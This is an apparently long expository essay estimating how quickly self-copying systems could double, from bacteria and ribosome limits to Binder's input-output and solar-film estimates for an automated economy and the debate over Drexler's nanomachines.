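Both bacteria take nearly three times as long to double on glucose as in broth. Laboratory broth usually contains digested milk protein and yeast extract, which supply ready-made amino acids. On glucose, the bacteria have to make their own. This takes energy and enzymes, and protein that goes into enzymes can't go into ribosomes.

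A cyanobacterium, which lives on light like a plant, needs proteins to collect light and capture CO₂, as well as everything that a glucose-fed bacterium needs. If its ribosomes worked as fast as *E. coli*'s fastest, it could double in 1.5 hours with only 5% of its protein in ribosomes. Most of the rest has to go into supplying the ribosomes with materials and energy.

Plants grow slowly in large part because rubisco is slow. Each of the enzyme's active sites requires protein containing about 3,000 carbon atoms, and at the 0.7 reactions per second typical inside a leaf, it takes about 70 minutes to capture that much carbon. If rubisco holds a tenth of the plant's carbon, it needs about 12 hours to capture enough for a whole new plant. Photorespiration and respiration release nearly half of the captured carbon, which raises this to about 22 hours. Because new growth also captures carbon, the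 plant's doubling time is shorter, at about 15 hours. The fastest duckweed takes twice as long to double, which is reasonably close for such a rough estimate. Cyanobacteria have faster rubisco and concentrate CO₂ around it, which helps them grow faster.

The ten-minute figure therefore covers only the last step of a longer process. A farm that grew its own feed, made its own milk and turned the milk into broth for bacteria could not keep growing faster than its plants. Among the organisms in the table, the cyanobacterium and the duckweed come closest to making everything they need from simple inputs, but they still start with purified water and dissolved minerals.

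### Why large organisms are slower

As a body gets larger, the surface that takes in food grows more slowly than the tissue that needs it. A bacterium absorbs food through its whole outer membrane, while a rat has to digest its food and pump it to every cell. A resting rat uses about 5 watts per kilogram. By England's figures, a growing *E. coli* cell releases about 1,300 watts per kilogram as heat.

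Among animals, energy use per kilogram falls in roughly inverse proportion to the fourth root of body mass, and doubling times lengthen by about the same factor. A 300-gram rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a fruit fly, and the fourth root of 300,000 is about 23.4. Multiplying the fly's doubling time of 1.8 days by 23.4 gives about 42 days, close to the rat's 47.

Animals also have to grow up before they can reproduce. Both halves of a divided bacterium start copying themselves immediately, whereas a rat needs about two months to mature. Most of the rat's cells, including its muscle, bone and nerve cells, never produce offspring and only help the few reproductive cells to do so.

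Animal cells are slow even without these delays. Fast-growing human cells take about a day to double in a dish. Each ribosome contains around 12,000 amino acids and adds only five or six per second, so the ribosome limit is about 25 minutes instead of four. In fruit fly embryos, the nuclei divide about every nine minutes at first, but the embryo isn't growing. It uses material its mother put into the egg, just as bacteria in broth use amino acids made by other organisms.

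### How close cells are to the limit

For cells that copy themselves with ribosomes, the fastest natural growth rates are roughly a ceiling for engineered systems. *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in ten minutes. A cell made entirely of ribosomes would take four to six, so *V. natriegens* grows at 40–60% of that theoretical maximum rate. An engineer who kept *E. coli*'s ribosomes and removed unnecessary proteins might get the doubling time below ten minutes, but not by much.

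A faster ribosome would move the limit. Ribosomes add 20 amino acids per second, which is slow compared with the 1,000 letters per second at which bacteria copy their DNA. Széliová and colleagues suggest that there has been little evolutionary pressure to speed up the ribosome's chemistry. I find this hard to believe for bacteria that compete by growing fast. When ribosomes limit growth, making them 10% faster would raise the growth rate by up to 10%, an enormous advantage by the standards of natural selection. After billions of years of evolution, ribosomes are more likely slow because they are hard to speed up. They have to pick the right one of 20 amino acids each time, and each amino acid arrives attached to a bulky RNA molecule, so working faster would probably cause more mistakes.

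The physical limits are much further away. Mehta and Kondev's lowest barrier allows a doubling time of ten seconds, 60 times shorter than that of *Vibrio natriegens*, and thermodynamics would permit much faster growth for the same heat. A machine with as many parts as a ribosome has amino acids would copy itself in under eight seconds if it added parts as fast as bacteria add nucleotides when copying DNA. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and these estimates ignore the time needed to supply and check the parts. But they show that the four-minute limit depends on the ribosome, so a self-copying system without ribosomes would have a different limit.

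## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

How fast an automated industry could copy itself depends on how long its machines would take to make everything in a second set. No fully automated industry exists to measure, but national statistics and energy budgets allow some estimates.

### Von Neumann's machine and closure

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to copy itself. His design has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that can duplicate any description, and a controller that runs them in turn. The machine also carries a description of these three parts only. The constructor follows the description to build a new machine, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the copier reproduces the description without interpreting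 it, the description does not have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

Cells do much the same, with ribosomes as the constructor and DNA-copying enzymes as the copier. Von Neumann worked out this logic several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann let his machine take its parts from a well-stocked store, which leaves out most of the work of copying. A self-copying system's closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that it can make. A system with 95% closure needs a tonne of imports for every 20 tonnes of new machinery, so it can grow exponentially only while its imports do too. If imports stay constant, the system adds the same amount of machinery each year, however fast its own machines work.

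### The closest machines so far

In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a robot of four motorized cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. It only had to stack four more cubes, which people had made and placed within reach. Like a bacterium in broth, it copied itself quickly because its complex components were supplied ready-made.

RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer developed at the University of Bath, makes about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owners buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer by hand. The project estimated that people had built about 4,500 of them in two and a half years, or one doubling every eleven weeks. Ordinary factories supplied the other half of the parts, and they would have struggled to make enough for many more doublings.

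IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has had robots assembling other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only the last step, and the plant does not smelt the steel or make the chips. In 1980 a NASA study group went further and proposed a lunar factory that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment and copy itself in roughly a year, though it would still import a few per cent of its parts from Earth.

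The last few per cent are hard to eliminate because every machine needs other machines. A robot arm contains motors, which contain copper wire and magnets. Its controller contains chips, and a chip plant has hundreds of kinds of equipment, each with its own suppliers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, therefore predicts that copying would take a whole set of factories rather than a single robot. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

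*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* disputes this. It acknowledges the economist Milton Friedman's lesson that no single person can make a pencil, but calls the idea that self-copying machinery would need a human economy "risible", since there are so many possible designs, including hybrids of living things and machines. That may turn out to be right, but the only industrial system currently known to make all of its own parts is an entire economy, so the best data come from economies.

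### A growth rate from government statistics

Governments publish input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses the 2017 US tables to estimate how fast the economy could expand if machines did all the work.

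Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the economy into 398 sectors. Each sector's output can go into making other goods, replacing worn-out equipment or adding new equipment. If nobody consumes anything and every sector grows at the same rate g, then:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each sector. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D gives the equipment worn out, and B gives the equipment and buildings required. The largest possible g is the Von Neumann growth rate.

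For example, suppose an economy makes only one product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 8 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of equipment in place. That leaves 42 cents to invest for every 80 cents of equipment, so the economy can grow at a continuously compounded rate of 52.5% per year and double in 1.3 years.

In the full calculation, the sectors also have to be in the right proportions. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from under 5% to almost 20%. Most consumer goods and services would disappear from the mix because they don't help build factories.

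Binder replaces workers with data centres and robots that cost $30,000 each. A robot working around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work per year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder then adds other costs one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times for factories that run day and night with normal maintenance stops, and for factories that never stop.

| Costs included so far | Normal stops (months) | No stops (months) |
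|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and data centres | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 | 15 |

A fully automated economy would double about once a year with current methods. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and got similar results for most.

In the original calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Binder's summary for general readers understates this effect by calling it insignificant.

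Metals are a smaller problem, since even after several doublings, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 per year at the costs expected for 2030, and one that ran on nuclear power would grow at 0.50. Four hours of storage won't power a solar grid through the night, as Binder acknowledges, so the solar figure is too optimistic for present technology.

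### Other routes to about a year

One of Forethought's two estimates of the first doubling time uses manufacturing statistics. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate they would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth, which Forethought treats as the doubling time. With continuous reinvestment it would be 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. Robots would add to the cost, but they could work day and night, and Forethought expects better management by AI to make production two to four times as fast. Its final estimate is roughly a year or less.

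The other method starts with a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price reflects a maker that already has a factory and can spread its cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to recover that cost about ten times as fast, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Forethought then halves this, again arriving at about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the price. Forethought gives this method less weight.

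The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked earlier on Binder's project, with suggesting the approach based on manufacturing statistics. The adjustments are also rough. The main text favours a year over a month or a decade, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

A commenter on Forethought's article offered a rougher check that uses energy instead of prices. Machinery takes around 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and uses 1–10 watts per kilogram while running. At 10 watts per kilogram, a machine would take about four months to use as much energy as went into making it, and at 1 watt per kilogram it would take about three years. A year is well within this range, but the range is wide enough to fit many other estimates.

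### Getting from today's economy to the fastest one

An economy can't grow at the Von Neumann rate until it has the right mix of industries. Binder shows the effect of a slow start with a simple model. Suppose investors put a share s of the existing economy's yearly output Y into an automated sector, which grows at rate g and reinvests everything. After t years it has this much capital:

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

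If each dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy when K = vY, which takes:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

With g at 0.6 per year and v at 3, investing 13% of output, about the share the United States now spends on physical capital, gives a wait of 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% gives a wait of 12.5 years. The investment is 130 times smaller, but the wait is less than three times as long because exponential growth makes up most of the difference.

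Binder also modelled the change for 71 sectors, without letting anyone's consumption fall. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Energy takes the longest, and Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at best, because most of them are houses or already make things people need. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

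### Faster growth with known methods

American industry chose its methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Automation would reverse this, so Binder recalculated the growth rate with methods that suit the new prices, using only technology that exists or once existed.

Automated firms don't need offices or canteens, and their vehicles don't need cabs. Removing these gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, and Binder is more confident in this change than in the others. Bringing average plants closer to the best ones helps modestly. Lighter, less durable equipment helps more. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the time it wears out the economy is a billion times larger and the machine's output is a negligible share of it. Binder estimates that a robot with its computing would cost about 8% of a worker's wage, so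 factories could also save on equipment by using more robot labour. Together these changes give a growth rate of 1.3–1.4 per year.

Old factories are useful models for an industry that copies itself. The Von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because industry kept replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed for each unit of output. Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With only the most reliable comparisons, and with offices and the like removed, growth reaches 1.12 per year. With every comparison and every other improvement that can be combined with them, it reaches 1.7–1.8. Binder's central range is 1–2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

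Delays become more important as growth speeds up. If capital could grow at rate a without delays, but new equipment takes a time τ to start working, then the actual rate r satisfies:

r = a × e^(−rτ)

With a delay of six months, an economy that would otherwise grow at 1 per year grows at 0.70, and one that would otherwise grow at 2 per year grows at 1.13. Doubling the productivity of the equipment therefore raises growth by only about 60%.

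Smaller machines might shorten both the work and the delays. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that a staffed machine shop could reproduce its own equipment in about a year. Most industrial processes run about N times faster when everything is N times smaller, since a cutting tool has less distance to cover. Shrinking everything fivefold, running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment would reduce the doubling time to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and tiny machines would eventually have to make large ones to be of much use.

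### A solar power system designed to last one year

To go beyond known methods, Binder starts with energy. Even if everything else were free, a power system with an energy payback time of T could not grow faster than:

r ≤ 1/T

A system that doubles every few weeks does not need panels that survive 25 years outdoors, because at any time most of its panels are new. Binder therefore designed a panel that lasts a year.

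The panel is a plastic film that a machine rolls out on the ground and fixes with steel staples. Two perovskite layers, each half a micron thick, absorb the light, and coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as a rooftop panel. Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it takes 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

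A power system also needs wires and storage. Binder's main design sends power 1,000 kilometres along aluminium lines on steel towers and stores energy in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the metal rust as they discharge. The main ingredient of these batteries costs almost nothing, but they return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. The table shows the energy needed for each watt of average power. A watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules per day.

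| Part | Energy to build (MJ per watt) | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The panels take the least energy of any part of the system. Most of the energy goes into moving the power, so the time needed to recover the energy used to build the system depends heavily on distance. The same system would recover that energy in 4.3 days if it used its power on the spot, and in 28 days if it sent the power 3,000 kilometres. If every material took only its thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the main design would recover its energy in 3.4 days.

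### Counting the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy that factories use, but not the energy needed to build them. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a factory's construction energy is spread over decades of output. In an economy growing at a fast rate r, the average age of a factory is only 1/r, so each product accounts for a much larger share of the construction energy.

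Aluminium smelting makes the largest difference. A smelting cell built to last a year takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 terajoules. The cell therefore has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. Making the aluminium for the power system accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days. The cell adds 2.97 × 16 × r days to the payback time, or about 46r. Binder adds up the same product for 36 processes and gets 154 days squared, so the full payback time in days is:

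T = 10.4 + 154r

The fastest possible growth is r = 1/T, which gives:

154r² + 10.4r = 1

r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

The doubling time is 0.693/0.054, or about 13 days. At this rate the factories add about 8 days to the payback time, bringing it to nearly 19 days. If factories took no energy to build, the system could double in about 7 days.

Delays also lengthen the doubling time. Energy spent τ days before a system produces any power counts e^(rτ) times as much, where r is the growth rate, because it could have gone into something already growing. At 0.054 per day, energy spent ten days early counts 1.7 times. Binder includes the time materials spend in each process, the wait for the first sunrise after installation, and two to five weeks to build and start up each factory. With these delays, the doubling time rises to 16 days.

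| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Doubling time (days) | With delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Those figures leave out the time materials spend in transit. Even if every link in the supply chain added twelve days, the four designs would still take only ten days to about a month to double.

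The construction times are very optimistic. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest large factories ever built, took 168 days. But the doubling time is fairly insensitive to such assumptions. It would rise to about 32 days if every factory in the main design took 168 days to build, or if the factories were as heavy as today's. If both were true, growth would be slower still.

### What nobody has demonstrated

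Nobody has built this power system, and several of its parts are unproven. The film would have to convert 25% of sunlight into electricity in mass production. The best laboratory cells of this type reach 28%, and making perovskites last outdoors is still a problem. The batteries rely on an iron-based catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 in a year. Binder used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help design the system and to estimate the size and construction time of the factories. Most of these factories would be one to six times lighter for their output than today's equivalents. Binder also assumes abundant robot labour.

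The 16-day limit is weaker than the formula suggests because, although r ≤ 1/T holds for any given system, T comes from one untested design. A better design could be faster, and problems with this one could make it much slower.

Materials would also run short quickly. Perovskite panels would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use. Iodine could come from seawater, and a different perovskite might avoid the need for caesium. Land is a firmer limit. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering every continent would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. Starting from 18 terawatts, roughly today's total power use, a system that doubled every 16 days would reach that in about four and a half months.

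The largest omission is the rest of industry. Binder calculates that if energy were free but all other industries kept their present methods, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, so the economy would double in five or six months instead of seven. For the economy to double every 16 days, those other industries would have to reproduce themselves about ten times as fast as present methods allow.

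Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and complicated factories. Machine tools take about 29 days to produce the value of their own replacements, including all the inputs, so they can double at most once every 20 days. Some of Binder's readers expect advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment for that, and that a larger industry can compensate for slow construction. Neither side has analyzed a chip plant the way Binder analyzed the smelting cell.

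### Possible or likely?

These results all describe what an automated economy could do if its owners reinvested nearly everything. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is more favourable and calls for more studies like the solar design, the only public example Epoch could find of detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. But Epoch treats such studies as a way to find a plausible path to a technology, and does not expect them to show when it will arrive.

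Binder accepts that regulation would slow automation but doubts it would stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that didn't. This is a political argument, which the input-output tables can't support.

Many economists doubt that AI will automate everything. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) identifies the obstacle as "weak links", tasks that hold back production even when machines do everything else very well. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that their paper projects output only 4% higher by 2040.

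Binder's reply is a calculation about closure. If machines can do all but one task in 20, the people who used to do the other 19 can move to the last one, and production can grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs out of workers. After that, growth could continue at the same pace only if machines could do the last task too. The calculation assumes that people can switch to the last task and that it takes no more than a twentieth of the work.

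## What biological growth rates imply for forecasts after advanced AI

An automated industry using known methods might double in about a year, while fruit flies with plenty of food can double in about two days. Several people who forecast the effects of AI use the flies as evidence of how fast industry could eventually grow. Getting from flies to factories takes five premises:

1. Some organism doubles in a certain time under known conditions.
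2. Machines can share whatever makes that speed possible, such as the organism's size, materials and food.
3. Such machines can also build everything an economy uses, including power lines and computer chips.
4. Somebody can supply their inputs on the scale of an industry.
5. Somebody can design them soon enough to matter for the forecast.

The first premise is the easiest to check. Forethought calculates its figure for flies from their life cycle. At 29°C an egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs per day, so one pair could become 202 adults in eight days if no egg dies. That is 6.7 doublings of 1.2 days each. Its figure for rats, about six weeks, comes from a school biology textbook. Different assumptions would change these numbers somewhat, but the other four premises are much less certain.

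### One fact as both floor and ceiling

In their article for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar chose flies and rats as examples because both have brains. Some bacteria double much faster, but they doubt that anything so simple could build up to complex machines. They treat the fly as proof that a self-copying thing with a brain can double in days, and add the rat as a more cautious example because flies are weak and not very clever. They call days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double. Davidson also discusses the case for weekly doublings in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

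The argument from flies treats their growth rate as both a floor and a ceiling for machines that could rebuild a modern economy. As a floor, it implies that the fastest such machines could grow at least as fast as flies, which is true only if something that fast can do the economy's work. As a ceiling, it implies that these machines could grow no faster than flies, which is true only if nothing faster can do that work. The growth rate of flies in a jar of food is not evidence for either premise.

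A commenter on Forethought's article asked why anyone would expect evolution to have found the shortest possible doubling time, and compared the claim to treating a cheetah's speed as the limit for robots. A co-author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term and now regards the figure as an estimate of the maximum speed, which is too slow if engineers can outdo evolution and too fast if flies could never rebuild an economy.

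The best evidence that biological growth rates are a ceiling for engineered systems is that larger and more sophisticated organisms usually take longer to reproduce. But an animal has to carry its own stomach, skeleton and reproductive organs, while an economy can divide their functions among specialized machines. As one commenter pointed out, an excavator doesn't need an oil refinery inside it. The slow breeding of rats is therefore weak evidence about how fast an industry with a rat's abilities could grow.

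The argument that biological growth rates are a floor for engineered systems has a different weakness. Forethought notes that a chip can run any program written in its machine code, but nobody has an equivalent code for instructing a fly. Even a fly strong enough for factory work would be hard to use.

### What algae can build

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use algae, which have no brain, as their existence proof. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain takes just over two. Algae also contain ribosomes, and the proteins that ribosomes build can make other materials, such as the mineral in bone and the lignin in wood. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough designer to use ribosomes to make better tools, then use those tools to build machines that evolution never reached. They therefore treat biology as a lower bound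 on what engineered systems can do.

Binder draws a narrower conclusion from the same organisms, that nothing like algae could power a real economy. Algae may copy themselves quickly, but they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances.

Other organisms can do some of this. Electric eels produce up to 860 volts, but only in short pulses, and the tallest trees exceed 100 metres but take centuries to grow. *Green goo is plausible*, a forum post, suggests designing organisms to serve as biological solar panels for data centres. An organism that combined these abilities would have to spend energy and material on each of them, so it would probably grow much more slowly than algae.

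Distance is the weakest of Binder's three objections, because algae could supply fuel instead of electricity. A tonne of oil holds about 38 gigajoules, and an electric train uses about 0.2 gigajoules to carry it 1,000 kilometres. Land is a bigger problem. In a sunny place, a square metre receives about 200 watts averaged over day and night. Algae that store 3% of that energy provide 6 watts of fuel, which a good power plant would turn into less than 4 watts of electricity. Binder's plastic solar film would deliver 40 watts from the same area.

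Algae might still replace part of an economy's equipment, but the remaining part would then set the pace. Suppose ordinary machinery takes a year to produce its own replacement and biological machinery takes two days. If biology replaced 90% of the equipment, the average payback time would be:

0.1 × 365 + 0.9 × 2 ≈ 38 days

That gives a doubling time of about 27 days, which would fall to about four days at 99%. Wires, chips and furnaces could therefore slow an economy a great deal even as a small part of it. This is the strongest version of Binder's reply.

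### Engineered insects

A commenter on Forethought's article proposed a way to combine the fast breeding of flies with the strength of large animals. The plan starts with 1,000 one-milligram flies carrying DNA designed by an AI. If they doubled every two days, they would reach the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram robots in 100 days. They would then merge into large working animals through something like metamorphosis, which would take a few more weeks. These biological robots would build ordinary mines, power plants and factories. Large animals breed slowly, but in this plan only the flies have to multiply.

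Davidson doubted several steps. Metamorphosis rebuilds a single organism, but each robot would need 100 million flies, and Davidson asked for any example of metamorphosis joining millions of small organisms. The nearest natural case may be a slime mould in which up to about 100,000 cells crawl together to form a slug a few millimetres long, with no muscles or bones. Davidson also suspected that larger animals reproduce slowly because of a constraint that is hard to avoid. Finally, human workers adapt to whatever the economy needs, but designers might not be able to encode that flexibility in DNA, and the animals might not be able to take instructions from an AI.

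Another commenter thought the design problem alone was decisive, because anyone who understood biology well enough to solve it would be so far ahead of us that the speed of industrial growth would no longer matter. The proposer replied that AIs of roughly human ability could solve it, given fast, accurate simulations of living things and the equivalent of a century or two of research. One sceptic compared relying on such simulations to training a weather model on British data and then trusting it in America. Some faults in living things also appear only after weeks or months of growth.

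If each test takes months, the flies' doubling time mainly affects how quickly copies follow a working design and has little effect on when the first useful robot appears. The proposal is most useful for questioning the usual assumption that metal robots come first and very small machines later. Davidson acknowledged some chance that industry would skip the robots and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

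A designed organism also has to keep making its product. As another commenter noted, making products for people costs an organism energy, so mutants that stop will outgrow the rest. Suppose production slows a microbe's growth by 10%, and one cell in 100 million carries a mutation that stops it. The mutants gain about a ninth of a doubling each time the producing cells double, so they become equally common after about 240 doublings, or eight months in a culture that doubles daily. Biotechnology companies can restart their cultures from frozen stock, but this would be much harder for an industry that spread by itself across open land.

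### Sixty doublings

A mass that doubles every two days doubles sixty times in four months, which multiplies it by 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. If food did not limit its growth, one milligram would become 1.15 billion tonnes, more than twice the weight of all living people.

A fly population that doubles every two days would outgrow its feed supply long before it reached a billion tonnes. Suppose a tonne of flies needs two tonnes of dry feed, which is a reasonable figure for farmed insects. The world harvests about 3 billion tonnes of grain per year, or 16 million tonnes every two days. After about 53 doublings there would be 8 million tonnes of flies, and their next doubling would use the whole two-day harvest. The flies could then add only about 8 million tonnes every two days, so growing to a billion tonnes would take another eight months instead of two weeks. Stored grain and crop waste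 would delay this point only briefly, because each doubling needs as much feed as all the earlier ones together.

Energy would run short soon afterwards. Living tissue contains about 5 megajoules per kilogram, so the flies would have to store energy at 14 terawatts to grow from half a billion tonnes to a billion in two days. About a week later, after three or four more doublings, they would need more than the roughly 130 terawatts that all the world's photosynthesis captures, even if they turned every joule into new tissue. *Green goo is plausible* cites farming as evidence of biology's "absurd growth rates", because a one-gram seed can become a one-kilogram plant within a few months. But that is only ten doublings, which over three months is about nine days each.

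Organisms may also copy themselves faster than machines largely because their inputs need less processing. A commenter on Forethought's article estimated that an animal needs around 1 megajoule to build a kilogram of itself, because its food already contains amino acids, while a kilogram of machinery takes around 100 megajoules. Davidson replied that duckweed grows on air, water and sunlight and still doubles in days. The commenter answered that a plant gets its elements already separated in air and water, while a smelter has to extract them from rock. Machines could share the plant's advantage if they were made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen rather than metal.

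Forethought argues that the human body shows robots could consist of abundant elements, so energy would run out before materials. It estimates the limit by giving robots 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at 100 watts each:

0.05 × (2 × 10¹⁷) / 100 = 10¹⁴ robots

That is about 12,000 robots per person. If each weighed 70 kilograms and was 18% carbon, like a human body, they would contain about 1,260 billion tonnes of carbon, more than the roughly 900 billion tonnes in the atmosphere. The oceans and limestone hold far more, but extracting it would take more equipment and energy. Energy would run out before carbon only if builders could use those sources without much of either.

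The time it takes to open a mine could limit how fast the economy grows. One commenter said it typically takes over a decade to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years to plan the mine and get permits, and 2.6 years to build it and start production. The reply from Forethought's side was that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the economy to one doubling every three years, because builders can start eight times as many mines at once and have enough when they open.

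If mines take three years to open and the economy doubles every year, it must start eight times as many mines as it currently needs. That is affordable because mining is only about 1% of output, according to Binder. If the economy doubled every month, it would have to start 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, times as many mines as it currently needed. Growth as fast as that of flies therefore requires mines that open within weeks, or machines that don't need mines.

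### The dispute over atomically precise manufacturing

Very small machines might avoid several of these problems. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed factories made of stiff, diamond-like parts that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exact positions, a process called mechanosynthesis. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, tiny self-copying factories of this kind could double every hour, using sunlight and air. The supplement also reports that Drexler expected one robot arm to need millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596.

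The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for that many "fingers". He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

Drexler answered in open letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003. He wrote that the proposed machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let an ordinary reaction join them, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, rather than use fingers to pick up single atoms. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where they can't make steel or silicon crystals, and asked what chemistry would replace them. Drexler pointed to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, but neither persuaded the other.

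Drexler was closer to right in the argument about whether mechanical "fingers" can control chemical reactions by positioning atoms. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, using only mechanical force. Positioning can therefore control a reaction, at least in some cases. But at one atom per second, building a gram of carbon would take more than a quadrillion years. The method is useful for manufacturing only if the tools can make enormous numbers of copies of themselves, and nobody has built a tool that can copy itself.

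The physicist Richard Jones objected on different grounds in *Soft Machines* (2004) and later essays. Jones accepts that nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them, but doubts that Drexler's are the right kind. In warm water, random motion shakes small objects, and surfaces stick together. Proteins use these effects to fold, assemble and move. Drexler's rigid parts would have to resist them, their surfaces might rearrange into other shapes, and a sealed factory would need a way to bring in raw materials without letting in contaminants. Jones also saw no practical route from existing tools to the first such machine.

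The argument about random motion turns partly on stiffness. If an arm has stiffness k, thermal motion pushes its tip a distance d off target with a relative probability of roughly:

e^(−kd²/2k_BT)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Take d as 0.15 nanometres, about the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. At room temperature an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre gives about 1 in 15, which is useless for exact placement. At 10 newtons per metre it gives about 1 in 600 billion. Drexler's argument for stiff materials is therefore sound physics, but the formula doesn't settle whether anyone can make such an arm or keep its surfaces clean.

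Cells support Jones's kind of nanotechnology more directly than Drexler's, because they show that soft machines in water can copy themselves in minutes, while dry diamond machinery has no natural example. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a goal doesn't depend on one design, since a thousand failed aircraft designs did not make flight impossible. That is a good reason not to call the goal impossible, but it doesn't help estimate a doubling time.

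The energy payback time of such machines gives a partial estimate of how fast they could grow if they worked. The table shows the doubling time that this payback time would allow for four layers. The diamond rows assume that the machinery extracts carbon from CO₂ using the thermodynamic minimum of 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

| Layer | Energy to make (MJ/m²) | Power (W/m²) | Doubling time |
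|---|---|---|---|
| Algae, 5 g of dry mass per m², 5% efficient | 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 hours |
| Binder's plastic solar film | 4.08 | 40 | 20 hours |
| Diamond, 1 micron thick | 0.115 | 40 | 33 minutes |
| Diamond, 1 millimetre thick | 115 | 40 | 23 days |

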